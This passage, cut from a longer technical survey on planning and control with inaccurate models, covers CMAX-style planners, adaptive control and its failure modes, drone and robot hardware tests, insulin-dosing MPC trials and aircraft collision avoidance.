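| CMAX | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| CMAX++ | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 17.0 | 10.8 |
| Adaptive CMAX++ | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| Model corrected from nearby examples | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 40.6 | 12.4 |
| Model corrected by a neural network | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 56.0 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 172.4 | 10.2 |

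Correcting the model from nearby examples was as reliable as CMAX++ and almost as fast by the end. CMAX++ had the advantage of needing fewer steps at the beginning. The comparison used only five set-ups, so small differences mean little.

In a second simulation, a robot had to drive 200 laps on each of ten tracks with icy patches that the model left out. CMAX was fast at first, but it completed all the laps on only two tracks because every action inside a patch had an unexpected result and received a penalty. CMAX++ and the adaptive version completed all the laps on every track, and the adaptive version was the fastest throughout.

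Vemula's doctoral thesis, *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees on Task Completeness* (2022), also analyses iterative learning control. This method carries out a whole plan on the real system, records the path, and uses the wrong model only to work out how to change the actions for the next attempt. Vemula finds that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, when the model error is large, the method can have a much smaller suboptimality gap than planning entirely with the model. However, the machine has to return to the start before each new attempt.

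### Fitting the model to the task

Engineers usually choose the parameters that give the smallest prediction error. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that the available models are often misspecified. Even the best-fitting one then makes errors, and it matters where they occur. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) proves that a planner can tolerate larger errors about plans with higher costs. Suppose three plans cost 10, 12 and 50. Errors of 1.5 in the first two estimates can make the second plan look better than the first, but an error of 30 in the third estimate still leaves that plan in last place.

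A less accurate model can lead to better plans. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compares ways for a robot car to predict human drivers. A misspecified model that treated people as pursuing goals gave the robot a higher reward than a more flexible learned model. Its wrong predictions partly made up for the planner's short horizon, and the robot merged more aggressively.

Vemula's *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them* describes Task-Aware Online Model Search (TOMS), which chooses model parameters by the cost of the resulting policy. For each set of parameters it tries, TOMS computes a policy and estimates its cost on the real system, using recorded transitions where they exist and an optimistic model elsewhere. A derivative-free search then looks for parameters with a lower estimated cost. With exact matching to recorded transitions and unlimited computation, the robot reaches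 the goal if at least one of the available models leads to a policy that would.

The test problem was a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. A rock slows the car at one place, but the model has only two parameters, which describe the shape of the hill, so no values of these can represent the rock. Fitting them for prediction accuracy might distort the whole hill to account for the rock. According to Vemula's thesis, TOMS did better than methods that minimized prediction error or relied on a fixed set of earlier data. But results on a problem with two state variables and two parameters are weak evidence of how the search would perform on a robot arm.

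### Where one failure is fatal

CMAX, CMAX++ and TOMS all learn from transitions that the robot has made. This was acceptable for the PR2 because a failed lift only stopped the arm. The braking car makes its first wrong transition when it is too close to the obstacle to stop, so recording the error would not help. The proofs exclude this case because they assume that the robot can reach the goal from every state.

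CMAX++ requires an optimistic model, which makes this worse. If the real braking deceleration is 5 m/s², a model that assumes 8 m/s² meets this requirement but makes the car brake too late. A model that assumes 5 m/s² would be safe on a dry road, but CMAX++ might then never try braking later, even where the car could. Methods that plan for a set of models instead need the set to include the worst case.

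Even a small risk per discovery adds up. If a robot has to discover ten wrong transitions and each has a 5 percent chance of destroying it, it survives all ten only about 60 percent of the time. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, a 2024 conference paper on learning where a model is accurate enough to plan with, notes that real-world data for this purpose are often expensive and dangerous to collect.

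An engineer can use both approaches in one machine. A robot arm working beside a person could always keep a worst-case distance from the person and use CMAX to find out which objects it can lift. That distance would have to allow for whatever the arm might do during a failed lift, including dropping the object.

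## Updating the model during operation: proofs and hardware tests

Online adaptation changes the model while the machine is running. A planner that only avoids the transitions its model gets wrong keeps making the same wrong predictions. With online adaptation, an update rule adjusts the model's parameters after each action using the residual, which is the difference between the observed and predicted next state, and the planner makes its next plan with the new values. Most such planners are certainty-equivalent, meaning they plan as if the current parameter estimates were exact.

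### Correcting one number

Suppose the real system is again x' = 1.2x + u, but the planner has to learn the coefficient and starts with an estimate a of 0.4. Without noise, the residual r is (1.2 − a)x. The simplest update is a gradient step,

a ← a + g·x·r,

which moves the estimate in the direction that would have made the residual smaller. The step size g sets how far it moves. Each update multiplies the error in a by 1 − gx², so the error shrinks only if gx² is below 2. A step size that works near the target can therefore overshoot when the state is large. Engineers often divide the step by 1 + x² to prevent this, which they call normalization.

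Starting from x = 1 with g = 0.5, the estimate goes from 0.4 to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.05 in three steps. The total cost is 3.3, compared with 65.6 if the planner keeps its first estimate and 1.95 for the best controller. The estimate stops at about 1.07 and never reaches 1.2, because by then the state is almost at its target and the residuals are too small to change the estimate further.

Recursive least squares finds the value of a that minimizes the sum of all squared residuals so far, and updates it after each measurement without going back over the old ones. Its steps get smaller as data accumulate, which averages out noise but makes the estimate slow to follow changes in the real coefficient. If the state stays near 1 for 1,000 steps and the coefficient then rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the estimate is only 1.23 after another 100 steps. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, which gives older residuals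 less weight. If each residual counts 5 percent less than the one after it, the estimate is almost 1.5 after those 100 steps.

### When the model has the wrong form

Now let the real system be

x' = 1.2x − 0.2x³ + u,

while the model is still x' = ax + u. If the machine operates at x = 2, the first two terms add up to 0.8, so the data fit a = 0.4 perfectly. Near x = 0 the cubic term is negligible and the data fit a = 1.2. Neither value is a mistake in estimation, and more data from either place would only confirm it.

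A planner tuned at x = 2 uses a gain of 0.21. If it then has to bring the state to 0, the first step takes the state from 2 to 0.38, but the next halving takes about 30 steps, because near 0 this gain shrinks the state by less than 1 percent a step. A constant push of 0.05 would hold the state at 0.61 under this gain, but at 0.08 under the gain for a = 1.2. Further adaptation would correct the estimate slowly, because small states give small residuals. At x = 0.38 and g = 0.1, each update removes 1.4 percent of the estimate's error.

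The gain of 0.79, tuned near 0, fails if a disturbance throws the state to 3. It sends the state to −4.2 and then into ever larger swings, while the gain of 0.21 would have brought it back. An adaptive planner with this model has to relearn its parameter every time the system moves to a new region, and until it does, it acts on the value from the old one. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adaptive controllers usually use linearized models, so many of them share this limitation. Even after adaptation settles, a model of the wrong form can cause a steady loss, as in the theorem on regret under misspecification.

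Adding the missing term solves the problem. The model x' = ax + bx³ + u is nonlinear in the state but linear in its unknown coefficients a and b, so the same update rules apply, but it needs more varied data. Measurements at x = 2 show only that a + 4b = 0.4, so they can't distinguish the true values from a = 0.4 and b = 0. One noise-free measurement at x = 1 adds the equation a + b = 1, and solving the two equations gives a = 1.2 and b = −0.2.

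### What the proofs assume

Engineers first built adaptive controllers in the 1950s for aircraft autopilots, which had to work over a wide range of speeds and altitudes. One flew on the X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early gradient method, the MIT rule, which could make the aircraft unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the measured error. From the 1960s, researchers instead derived update rules from a stability proof. They chose a quantity that combines the errors in the state and the parameters, and designed the rule so that this quantity could never rise.

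In the one-state system, if gx² is at most 1 and there is no noise, each update lowers (1.2 − a)²/g by at least the square of the residual. This quantity starts at 1.28 in the example and can't fall below zero, so the squared residuals can add up to no more than 1.28 however long the system runs. In the example they add up to 0.82. The bound proves that prediction errors approach zero, but not that the estimate becomes correct.

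The estimate can become correct only if the data vary enough to distinguish every parameter from the others, a condition called persistent excitation. Normal operation often doesn't provide this, because a good controller keeps the state steady. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the dilemma to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that the best action under uncertainty has to balance probing, which improves the model, with caution, which keeps the system stable, because too much of either undermines the other.

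The simplest proofs also assume no disturbances, and without that assumption even a correct estimate can become wrong. Suppose a constant push of 0.5 acts on x' = 1.2x + u, but the model leaves it out. The state settles at 0.84 instead of 0, and the update rule raises the coefficient a to compensate. This raises the gain and moves the state closer to 0, but the residual never disappears, so a keeps rising. With g = 0.1, the estimate drifts from 1.2 to about 2.5 in roughly 150 steps, and the gain is then so high that the real system starts to oscillate.

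### Rohrs' counterexample

In the early 1980s Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that a small omission in the model could have a worse effect. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the numbers for their example. The system is stable and takes about a second to respond to a command. The controller applies u = 1.5r − Kx, where r is the external command and x is the output, and adjusts K so that x matches a desired response. The right value of K is 1. In the model, a higher K makes the system settle faster and can never destabilize it.

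The model leaves out a fast lag, such as an actuator taking about a quarter of a second to carry out most of a command. With this lag, any K above 17 makes the real system unstable. The right value is 1, so the margin seems comfortable.

The command that causes the problem is a constant 0.3 plus an oscillation of 1.85 at about 2.6 cycles per second. At this frequency the two lags together delay the output by half a cycle, so it moves in the opposite direction to the command. A higher K therefore amplifies the oscillation instead of damping it, and the update rule raises K again because the error has grown. The constant part of the command pulls K back towards 1, but not quite enough to offset these increases.

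The drift is slow enough to miss. In Hussain and colleagues' simulation, K took about 23 minutes to climb from 0.65 to the cap they had set. When they removed the cap, the system became unstable. With a command that oscillated half as fast, K never came near the cap, so a test with that command would not have revealed the problem.

This controller adjusts its gain directly, without estimating a model first. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites several examples of such direct schemes becoming unstable because of unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances. The constant-push example shows that estimating the model first doesn't prevent drift.

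### Ways to stop the drift

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the responses to Rohrs into two groups. Some keep the update rule and require commands that vary enough to stop the estimate from drifting. Others change the rule, and the constant-push example shows the effect of each change.

A dead zone stops the update whenever the residual is no larger than the disturbances alone could produce. With a dead zone of 0.5, the push alone leaves the estimate at 1.2. But the engineer has to know the size of the disturbances, and the rule does not correct model errors that produce residuals below 0.5.

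Leakage pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, or towards a prior guess, at every step. If each step removes 5 percent of the distance to a prior guess of 1.2, the estimate stops drifting at about 1.5. When no new data arrive, leakage also erases what the system has learned. With a leak of 1 percent per step towards zero, an estimate of 1.2 falls to 0.6 after 69 steps without new data, and the table for the one-state system lists an extra cost of 139 percent for an estimate of 0.6.

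Projection keeps the estimate within fixed limits. A limit of 1.5 would stop the drift at a value where the real system is still stable. Normalization limits the size of each step but not its direction, so on its own it would mainly slow the drift.

Hussain and colleagues prove that projection alone keeps every signal bounded in Rohrs' example, whatever the command. They cap K at 16.7, just below the value at which the system becomes unstable. Choosing such a cap requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out. The proof also shows only that the signals stay bounded. With a constant command of 10, K cycled endlessly, reaching the cap and leaving it again.

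### A guarantee for adaptive MPC

Classical adaptive controllers don't plan ahead, and most cannot handle limits on actions and states. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (March 2026) combines a receding-horizon planner with a gradient update and projection. After each step, the controller corrects the model parameters in proportion to the residual, moves them to the nearest values in a known allowed set, and plans as if they were exact.

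The main theorem bounds the squared distance from the target plus the squared violation of the state limits, summed over the whole run. This total is at most

C₁ × (sum of squared disturbances + sum of squared measurement noise + total parameter movement) + C₂ × (squared initial parameter error + squared initial distance from the target).

The initial parameter error adds a fixed amount to the total, however long the system runs. If there are no disturbances, noise or parameter changes, the total stays finite and the system converges to its target. Parameter movement is the sum of the sizes of all changes, so increases and decreases do not cancel. A motor that suddenly loses 40 percent of its strength adds 0.4, while one whose strength wavers by 1 percent at every step adds 10 over a thousand steps.

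The proof reuses the argument for the one-state system. Each update lowers a measure of parameter error by at least the squared prediction error, and noise, disturbances and parameter changes can raise that measure by only a limited amount. The proof then shows that the planner tolerates prediction errors whose total is bounded in this way.

The theorem requires a model that is linear in its unknown parameters. The cubic system meets this condition if the model includes the cubic term. If the model omits that term, it counts as a disturbance, and at x = 2 it adds 1.6², or 2.56, to the bound at every step.

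If the system settles by itself under any constant action, the theorem allows noise, disturbances and initial parameter error of any size, provided that their bounds are known. For an unstable system, they must be small, and the state must start in a region from which the planner can recover. This restriction is unavoidable when actions are limited. In the one-state system, for example, no action between −1 and 1 can bring back a state above 5. A larger region requires a smaller step size in the update, so the planner adapts more slowly.

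State limits are soft in this method, so the planner may cross them, subject to a penalty. The theorem bounds only the sum of the squared violations, so one violation of 1 m counts the same as a hundred violations of 10 cm, although only the first might be a collision. The paper tests the method in simulation, on a chain of masses and springs and on a quadcopter flying around obstacles.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (October 2026) also covers certainty-equivalent control with a model of the wrong form. It proves stability if the unmodelled part of the dynamics is small enough and grows at most linearly with the states and actions. A missing cubic term breaks this condition when the state is large. The paper points out that using a larger neural network as the model may leave less of the dynamics unmodelled, but can also lower the amount of unmodelled dynamics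 that the controller tolerates.

### A drone in a wind tunnel

Hardware tests show how well adaptation works when the model's exact form is unknown. The best-known example, *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), splits the model of the wind's force on a drone into two parts. A neural network, trained in advance on 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds, computes a few basic force patterns from the drone's motion. During flight, the controller updates only the coefficients that mix these patterns, using both the residual force and the deviation from the planned path. The model is therefore linear in those coefficients, as in the theorems.

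The 2.6 kg drone flew a 2.5 m wide figure of eight in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The table gives its average distance from the path over six laps, in centimetres. The network's training data included no winds above 6.1 m/s, so the last three columns show results in winds it was not trained on.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
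| Non-adaptive, with slow error correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI (adaptive) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 (adaptive) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's update without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The fourth row separates the effect of adaptation from the effect of a better model form. In the strongest steady wind, adaptation alone cut the error from 21.6 to 11.2 cm, and adding the network cut it to 8.7 cm. The network mattered more in the varying wind, where it lowered the error from 12.1 to 6.9 cm. A controller without the network has to re-estimate the force whenever the drone turns or speeds up. The network's patterns already account for that motion, so the coefficients change only when the wind does.

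O'Connell and colleagues attribute the errors of the simpler adaptive controllers to lag. These controllers must filter a noisy estimate of the force, and removing more noise delays the estimate further. Neural-Fly's update also includes regularization, which Annaswamy and Fradkov describe as the machine-learning parallel to the modified update rules of the 1980s. Regularization lets O'Connell and colleagues prove stability without requiring persistent excitation, so the drone needs no extra movements to keep the estimates accurate.

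The drone also flew through gates 110 cm wide, 25 cm wider than itself, in a wind of 3.1 m/s. In an outdoor test with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 4.9 m/s, the average error was 7.5 cm, twice the error in a similar wind in the tunnel. O'Connell and colleagues note that the less precise position estimates outdoors made the force estimates less precise.

### A robot that loses a leg

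An ordinary neural network has thousands of parameters, and a second or so of data is far too little to retrain it. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a network to be easy to update. During training, the program makes one gradient step on a short stretch of data and measures how well the updated network predicts the next stretch. It then changes the network's starting parameters to improve that prediction. This is a form of meta-learning.

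During operation, the program returns to the same starting parameters after every action and updates them with the most recent data. Parameter errors therefore can't build up over time as they do in Rohrs' example, but the model also keeps none of its earlier updates.

The tests used a small six-legged robot, with about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces as training data. On those surfaces adaptation made almost no difference, with an average cost over four paths on each surface of 4.23 with adaptation and 4.24 with a fixed model. The paper shows a clear advantage for adaptation in conditions that were not in the training data, when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received wrong position readings. It presents these results in a chart without stating the numbers.

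Nagabandi and colleagues also gave an ordinary network the same kind of gradient updates during operation. In simulated tasks that required fast adaptation, this did worse than leaving the network unchanged, because the updates were too slow. The advantage on the real robot therefore came from training the network to adapt. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) describes a later test of model-based meta-learning on a real four-legged robot, in which a separate set of numbers encoded the current conditions.

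### Varied training instead of updates

A model can also respond to changed conditions while its parameters stay fixed. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (*SkyJEPA*, June 2026) trained a drone model entirely in simulation, on 20,000 ten-second flights by 500 drones whose masses and motor strengths varied by up to 50 percent in either direction. The model receives the present state and the last half second of states and actions, so it can pick up signs of how the current drone behaves. It predicts in a latent space, and a second network turns its predictions into corrections to a simple physical model of flight.

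An onboard planner continually compared 512 action sequences over a 0.75-second horizon. The training data included no flights by the real drone. Rao and colleagues compared the planner with two others whose networks predict the next state directly, one of them trained with a penalty for physically implausible predictions. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres, averaged over five outdoor flights.

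| Flight | SkyJEPA | Direct prediction with physics penalty | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Figure of eight | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Lemniscate, up to 7.2 m/s | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Circle with different propellers | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Circle with a 300 g load | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

SkyJEPA had the lowest error in every test, but the load nearly doubled its error on the circle. The load added 23 percent to the drone's mass, which was well within the range of the training simulations, but a suspended or off-centre load can also affect a drone in other ways. Half a second of history evidently let the model tolerate the change without fully compensating for it.

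An update during flight might have reduced that error, but all three planners used fixed models, so the tests don't show whether it would have. Rao and colleagues avoided updates because updating requires extra computation and safeguards against a bad intermediate model. Neural-Fly's outdoor error was 7.5 cm and SkyJEPA's error was 24 to 46 cm, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the two drones flew different paths at different speeds and the papers average the error differently.

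In simulated tests, the second network's rollouts had an average position error of 1.43 m, compared with 5.56 m for a network with no built-in physics. As with the missing cubic term, the form of the model mattered a great deal even though training data were plentiful.

### Fast updates, noise and sudden faults

Every method here requires a choice of how much weight to give the latest data. The table shows the effect of this choice for the one-state system with a gradient update. In the second and third columns, the state stays near 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column is a separate test without noise, with actions limited to between −1 and 1. The planner's model has the correct coefficient, 0.4, until a fault suddenly raises the true value to 1.5 while the state is 1.

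| Step size g | Updates to remove 90% of an error | Typical random error in the estimate | After the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.12 | state peaks at 1.3 and recovers |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.05 | state peaks at 1.8 and recovers |
| 0.02 | 114 | 0.02 | state passes 2 and cannot recover |

The slowest update gives the most accurate estimate in ordinary conditions, but it leads to loss of control after the fault. After three steps the state has passed 2, and beyond that point even the strongest allowed action can't stop it growing.

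The fastest update is vulnerable to bad sensor readings instead. If the true coefficient is 1.2 and one reading is too low by 2, an update with g = 0.5 moves the estimate from 1.2 to 0.2, and the control gain for that estimate lets the state grow. With g = 0.02, the estimate moves only to 1.16. A dead zone or a limit on each step would reduce the effect of the bad reading, but would also slow the response to a real fault, because the first residual is similar in both cases.

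Using half a second of history involves the same compromise. In simulations by Rao and colleagues, the model's typical error was about 55 percent lower than that of direct prediction when no noise was added to the model's inputs, but only about 10 percent lower at the highest noise level.

The hardware studies give little information about the bottom row of the table. They report how closely a machine followed its path, not how often it crashed. SkyJEPA's planner made 55 flights in the tests with published errors. Even if none crashed, the true crash rate in those conditions could be as high as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The experimenters also chose the conditions, such as a steady or smoothly varying wind, a load or a new set of propellers. The missing leg is the only mechanical failure among them, and a small robot on a laboratory floor can survive a bad response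 to it.

In all three studies, the team that developed the method also ran the tests and set up the controllers it was compared with. An adaptive controller's results depend heavily on its step size and filters, so a poorly tuned comparison controller can make a new method look better than it is. Tests by another team, on a different machine and with faults the developers had not seen, would be stronger evidence.

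## Insulin dosing and aircraft collision avoidance: trials and large-scale testing

Tests of adaptive drones and robots cover dozens of runs, too few to measure rare failures. Two other uses of simple models have had far more testing because people's lives depend on them. Insulin pumps plan doses with a rough model of the body, and doctors have tested them in randomised trials. A new collision-avoidance system for airliners plans escapes with a rough model of flight, and its developers have tested it in millions of simulated encounters.

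### A linear model of blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 mg/dL, which can quickly lead to confusion or unconsciousness. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. An automated system reads a glucose sensor, typically every five minutes, and adjusts the insulin flow from a pump. Many systems use MPC to plan doses for the next few hours.

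A minimal linear model for this has three state variables: glucose G, insulin that has yet to act q, and carbohydrate still in the gut m. Over five minutes,

G' = G − 0.06sq + 0.1cm

q' = 0.94q + u

m' = 0.9m + carbohydrate eaten.

Here u is the insulin delivered above or below the background dose that balances the liver's glucose output. The sensitivity s is the total fall in glucose per unit of insulin, and c is the total rise per gram of carbohydrate. Half of a dose acts in the first hour and about 90 percent within three hours.

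Suppose s is 40 mg/dL and c is 4 mg/dL. A 60 g meal then raises glucose by 240 mg/dL, so the planner gives 6 units. If the person starts at 120 mg/dL but s is really 50 that day, the same dose takes glucose down to 60 unless the pump corrects it. If s is really 30, glucose ends at 180, the top of the target range. Glucose ends 60 mg/dL away from its starting level in both cases, but only the low reading is immediately dangerous.

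### How the body departs from the model

The right value of s varies from person to person. Among the 100 simulated adults in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026), the daily insulin requirement ranges from 0.33 to 1.22 units per kilogram of body weight. A person's sensitivity also changes over the day, and exercise can raise it for hours.

The linear form is also wrong. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) describes a 2013 revision of the UVA/Padova simulator, a detailed computer model of people with diabetes. In that version, insulin's effect on glucose uptake increases nonlinearly once glucose falls below a threshold. A model with a constant s therefore underestimates the fall when glucose is already low. The model above also has no input for exercise, and it includes a meal only if the user announces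 it. After an unannounced meal, the planner doses insulin in response to the rise in glucose, but the insulin acts too late to prevent the peak.

Researchers can create such mismatches deliberately in simulation. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus Patients* (2021) plans with a simplified model that was developed for minipigs and refitted to human data. The virtual patients come from the richer UVA/Padova simulator, and their sensitivity varies over the day. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) sets several controllers, including a linear MPC, to one virtual patient's parameters and tests them on another patient for three days with ten unannounced meals. The second patient may be harder to control even with the right parameters, so running two controllers on the same patient, with only one tuned to that patient, would measure the effect of the mismatch most cleanly.

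*Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) keeps the same ten virtual patients and increases their insulin resistance by 25 percent. The controller receives no information about the change. In *A contraction theory approach to observer-based controller design for glucose regulation* (2022), sensitivity varied by up to 30 percent in either direction over 100 simulations. Glucose stayed in the target range at least 84 percent of the time and never fell below 70 mg/dL. This result shows that feedback can compensate for an error of this size, but the controller was not an MPC planner, and a planner might do worse.

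### Safeguards against too much insulin

One safeguard is to penalise low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Suppose s is equally likely to be 30, 40 or 50, and the planner has to choose one dose for the 60 g meal. If each mg/dL above or below 120 carries the same penalty, the best dose is 6 units. If each mg/dL below 120 carries five times the penalty, the best dose is 4.8 units, which leaves glucose at 120 if s is 50, 168 if s is 40 and 216 if s is 30. The pump can correct the two higher levels by adding insulin later, but it can't correct a low level by removing insulin it has already delivered.

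Dose limits give further protection. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) limits insulin on board, the insulin delivered but yet to act (q in the model above). With a limit of 3 units and 2.5 units on board, the pump can add only 0.5 units, however high the predicted glucose. This prevents the planner from piling up doses before the first has had time to work. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a final safety layer to keep every dose within programmed bounds. Both limits still apply when the glucose prediction is wrong, although the limit on insulin on board relies on an estimate of how fast insulin acts.

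The pump can also suspend the background flow, but this works slowly. Suppose the user overestimates the 60 g meal and takes 7.8 units instead of 6. In the linear model, the extra 1.8 units eventually lower glucose by 72 mg/dL. If the background flow is 1 unit an hour, suspending it for 108 minutes withholds the same amount of insulin. Glucose then falls below the intended path by at most about 25 mg/dL if the suspension starts at once, or about 45 mg/dL if it starts an hour later.

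Online adjustment corrects errors that last longer. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* describes an algorithm that shifts one dosing parameter slightly up or down every day and another every two days, and tracks a measure of glucose risk. The shifts provide the varied data that an adaptive controller needs. The method adapts over days, so it can't correct a change in insulin sensitivity during an afternoon's exercise. *CHoKI-based MPC* reports that its learned model was less effective in simulations when sensitivity varied, and suggests updating the model according to current glucose and insulin to handle changes during the day.

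### What the insulin trials measured

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested an MPC system in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each participant used the automated system for 12 days and a glucose sensor with an ordinary pump for 12 days, in random order. They went about their everyday lives without remote monitoring. For safety, the system used a less aggressive version of the researchers' earlier algorithm.

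The median time in the target range rose from 61 to 69 percent, a gain of almost two hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.5 to 1.6 percent, or from about 50 to 23 minutes a day. The system therefore reduced both high and low glucose, even with a cautious algorithm. But a quarter of the participants still spent more than 2.7 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 39 minutes a day. Zhang and colleagues warn that group averages can obscure hypoglycaemia in the most vulnerable members.

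*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* tested the system's response to wrong doses in 12 adults, who stayed in a hotel under supervision for 54 hours. They ate identical meals, once with the right insulin dose and once with 130 percent of it. In the four hours after the meal, the median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was zero for both doses. The middle half of the results was also zero, though a few of the 12 people could still have had a low reading. The error was in the user's dose for one meal, whereas a wrong s in the planner's model could last much longer.

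*Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System* tested the system in 36 adults, adolescents and children over four days with daily exercise and unrestricted meals. The average time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in the three age groups. Only the adults had a statistically significant reduction compared with their usual treatment in the preceding week. The order of treatments was not random, and participants were supervised only while using the automated system, so other differences between the two periods may have affected the result.

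Records from ordinary use cover many more people. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed data from 9,451 users of an automated pump that went on sale in the United States in January 2020. The automation was active for a median of 94.2 percent of the time. However, the analysis included only people with more than a year of data from using the system, so it provides little information about those who gave it up early.

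Each of these results reflects the whole system, so none isolates the effect of the glucose model. In the 36-adult trial, the automated system was working only 90.2 percent of the time, so even a perfect model could not have helped during the other 9.8 percent. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of another automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their average time in range was 52.8 percent with the system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. One participant had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, which could be mistaken for a dosing error, but the algorithm was not operating at the time.

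*Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials that compared automated systems with conventional treatment, so its results don't measure the harm due to model error. To measure that harm, a trial would have to compare two automated systems that differed only in their models.

### Aircraft as points with random accelerations

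Developers of aircraft systems can make this kind of comparison in simulation. Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. It is a deterministic planner with many hand-written rules for handling departures from its predictions.

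*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, which plans with probabilities. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version in detail. This version treats each aircraft as a point with a random vertical acceleration each second, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², about a tenth of gravity. After an advisory and a delay, the simulated pilot accelerates at a set rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The model leaves out lift, drag, thrust and wind.

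Leaving out variables such as bank angle keeps the collision avoidance problem small enough to solve. The simplest version has five state variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach, and one variable for the status of the advisory and the pilot's response. Dividing these into steps gives 8.7 million combinations. One more variable with 21 possible values would raise the number to 183 million.

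The random accelerations represent everything the model leaves out, and they make the predicted position less certain further into the future. In the model, an aircraft that starts in level flight typically strays about 55 ft from its original altitude in 10 seconds and 155 ft in 20. A real pilot climbs steadily and levels off at an assigned altitude, so accelerations in successive seconds are related. The model treats them as independent, so its form is wrong even if the standard deviation is right.

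A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The planner assigns this a cost of 1 and an initial alert a cost of 0.01. Strengthening or reversing the advice has a cost similar to that of an alert. Ignoring those later costs, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call their choice of costs somewhat arbitrary.

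A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected cost of each action in each state. This takes about ten minutes and produces a table of about 300 MB. On board, the system estimates the aircraft's state once a second and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

In one simulated encounter, TCAS advised a climb because a straight-line prediction showed the aircraft passing safely above the intruder. Ten seconds later it reversed the advice. The intruder then stopped climbing and began to descend, and the two aircraft passed 94 ft apart vertically. The probabilistic planner waited longer before its first alert, then advised a descent and later a steeper one, which gave a separation of 396 ft. It often delays an alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it may become clear within a few seconds which one will end up higher.

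### Tests against TCAS

The first large comparison gave the new planner an advantage, because the simulated aircraft moved according to the planner's own model. The results therefore show how well the method can perform when its model is correct. In these head-on encounters, the planner had 3 near-collisions and TCAS had 169. The planner also gave 31 percent fewer alerts than TCAS and reversed its advice about one-twentieth as often.

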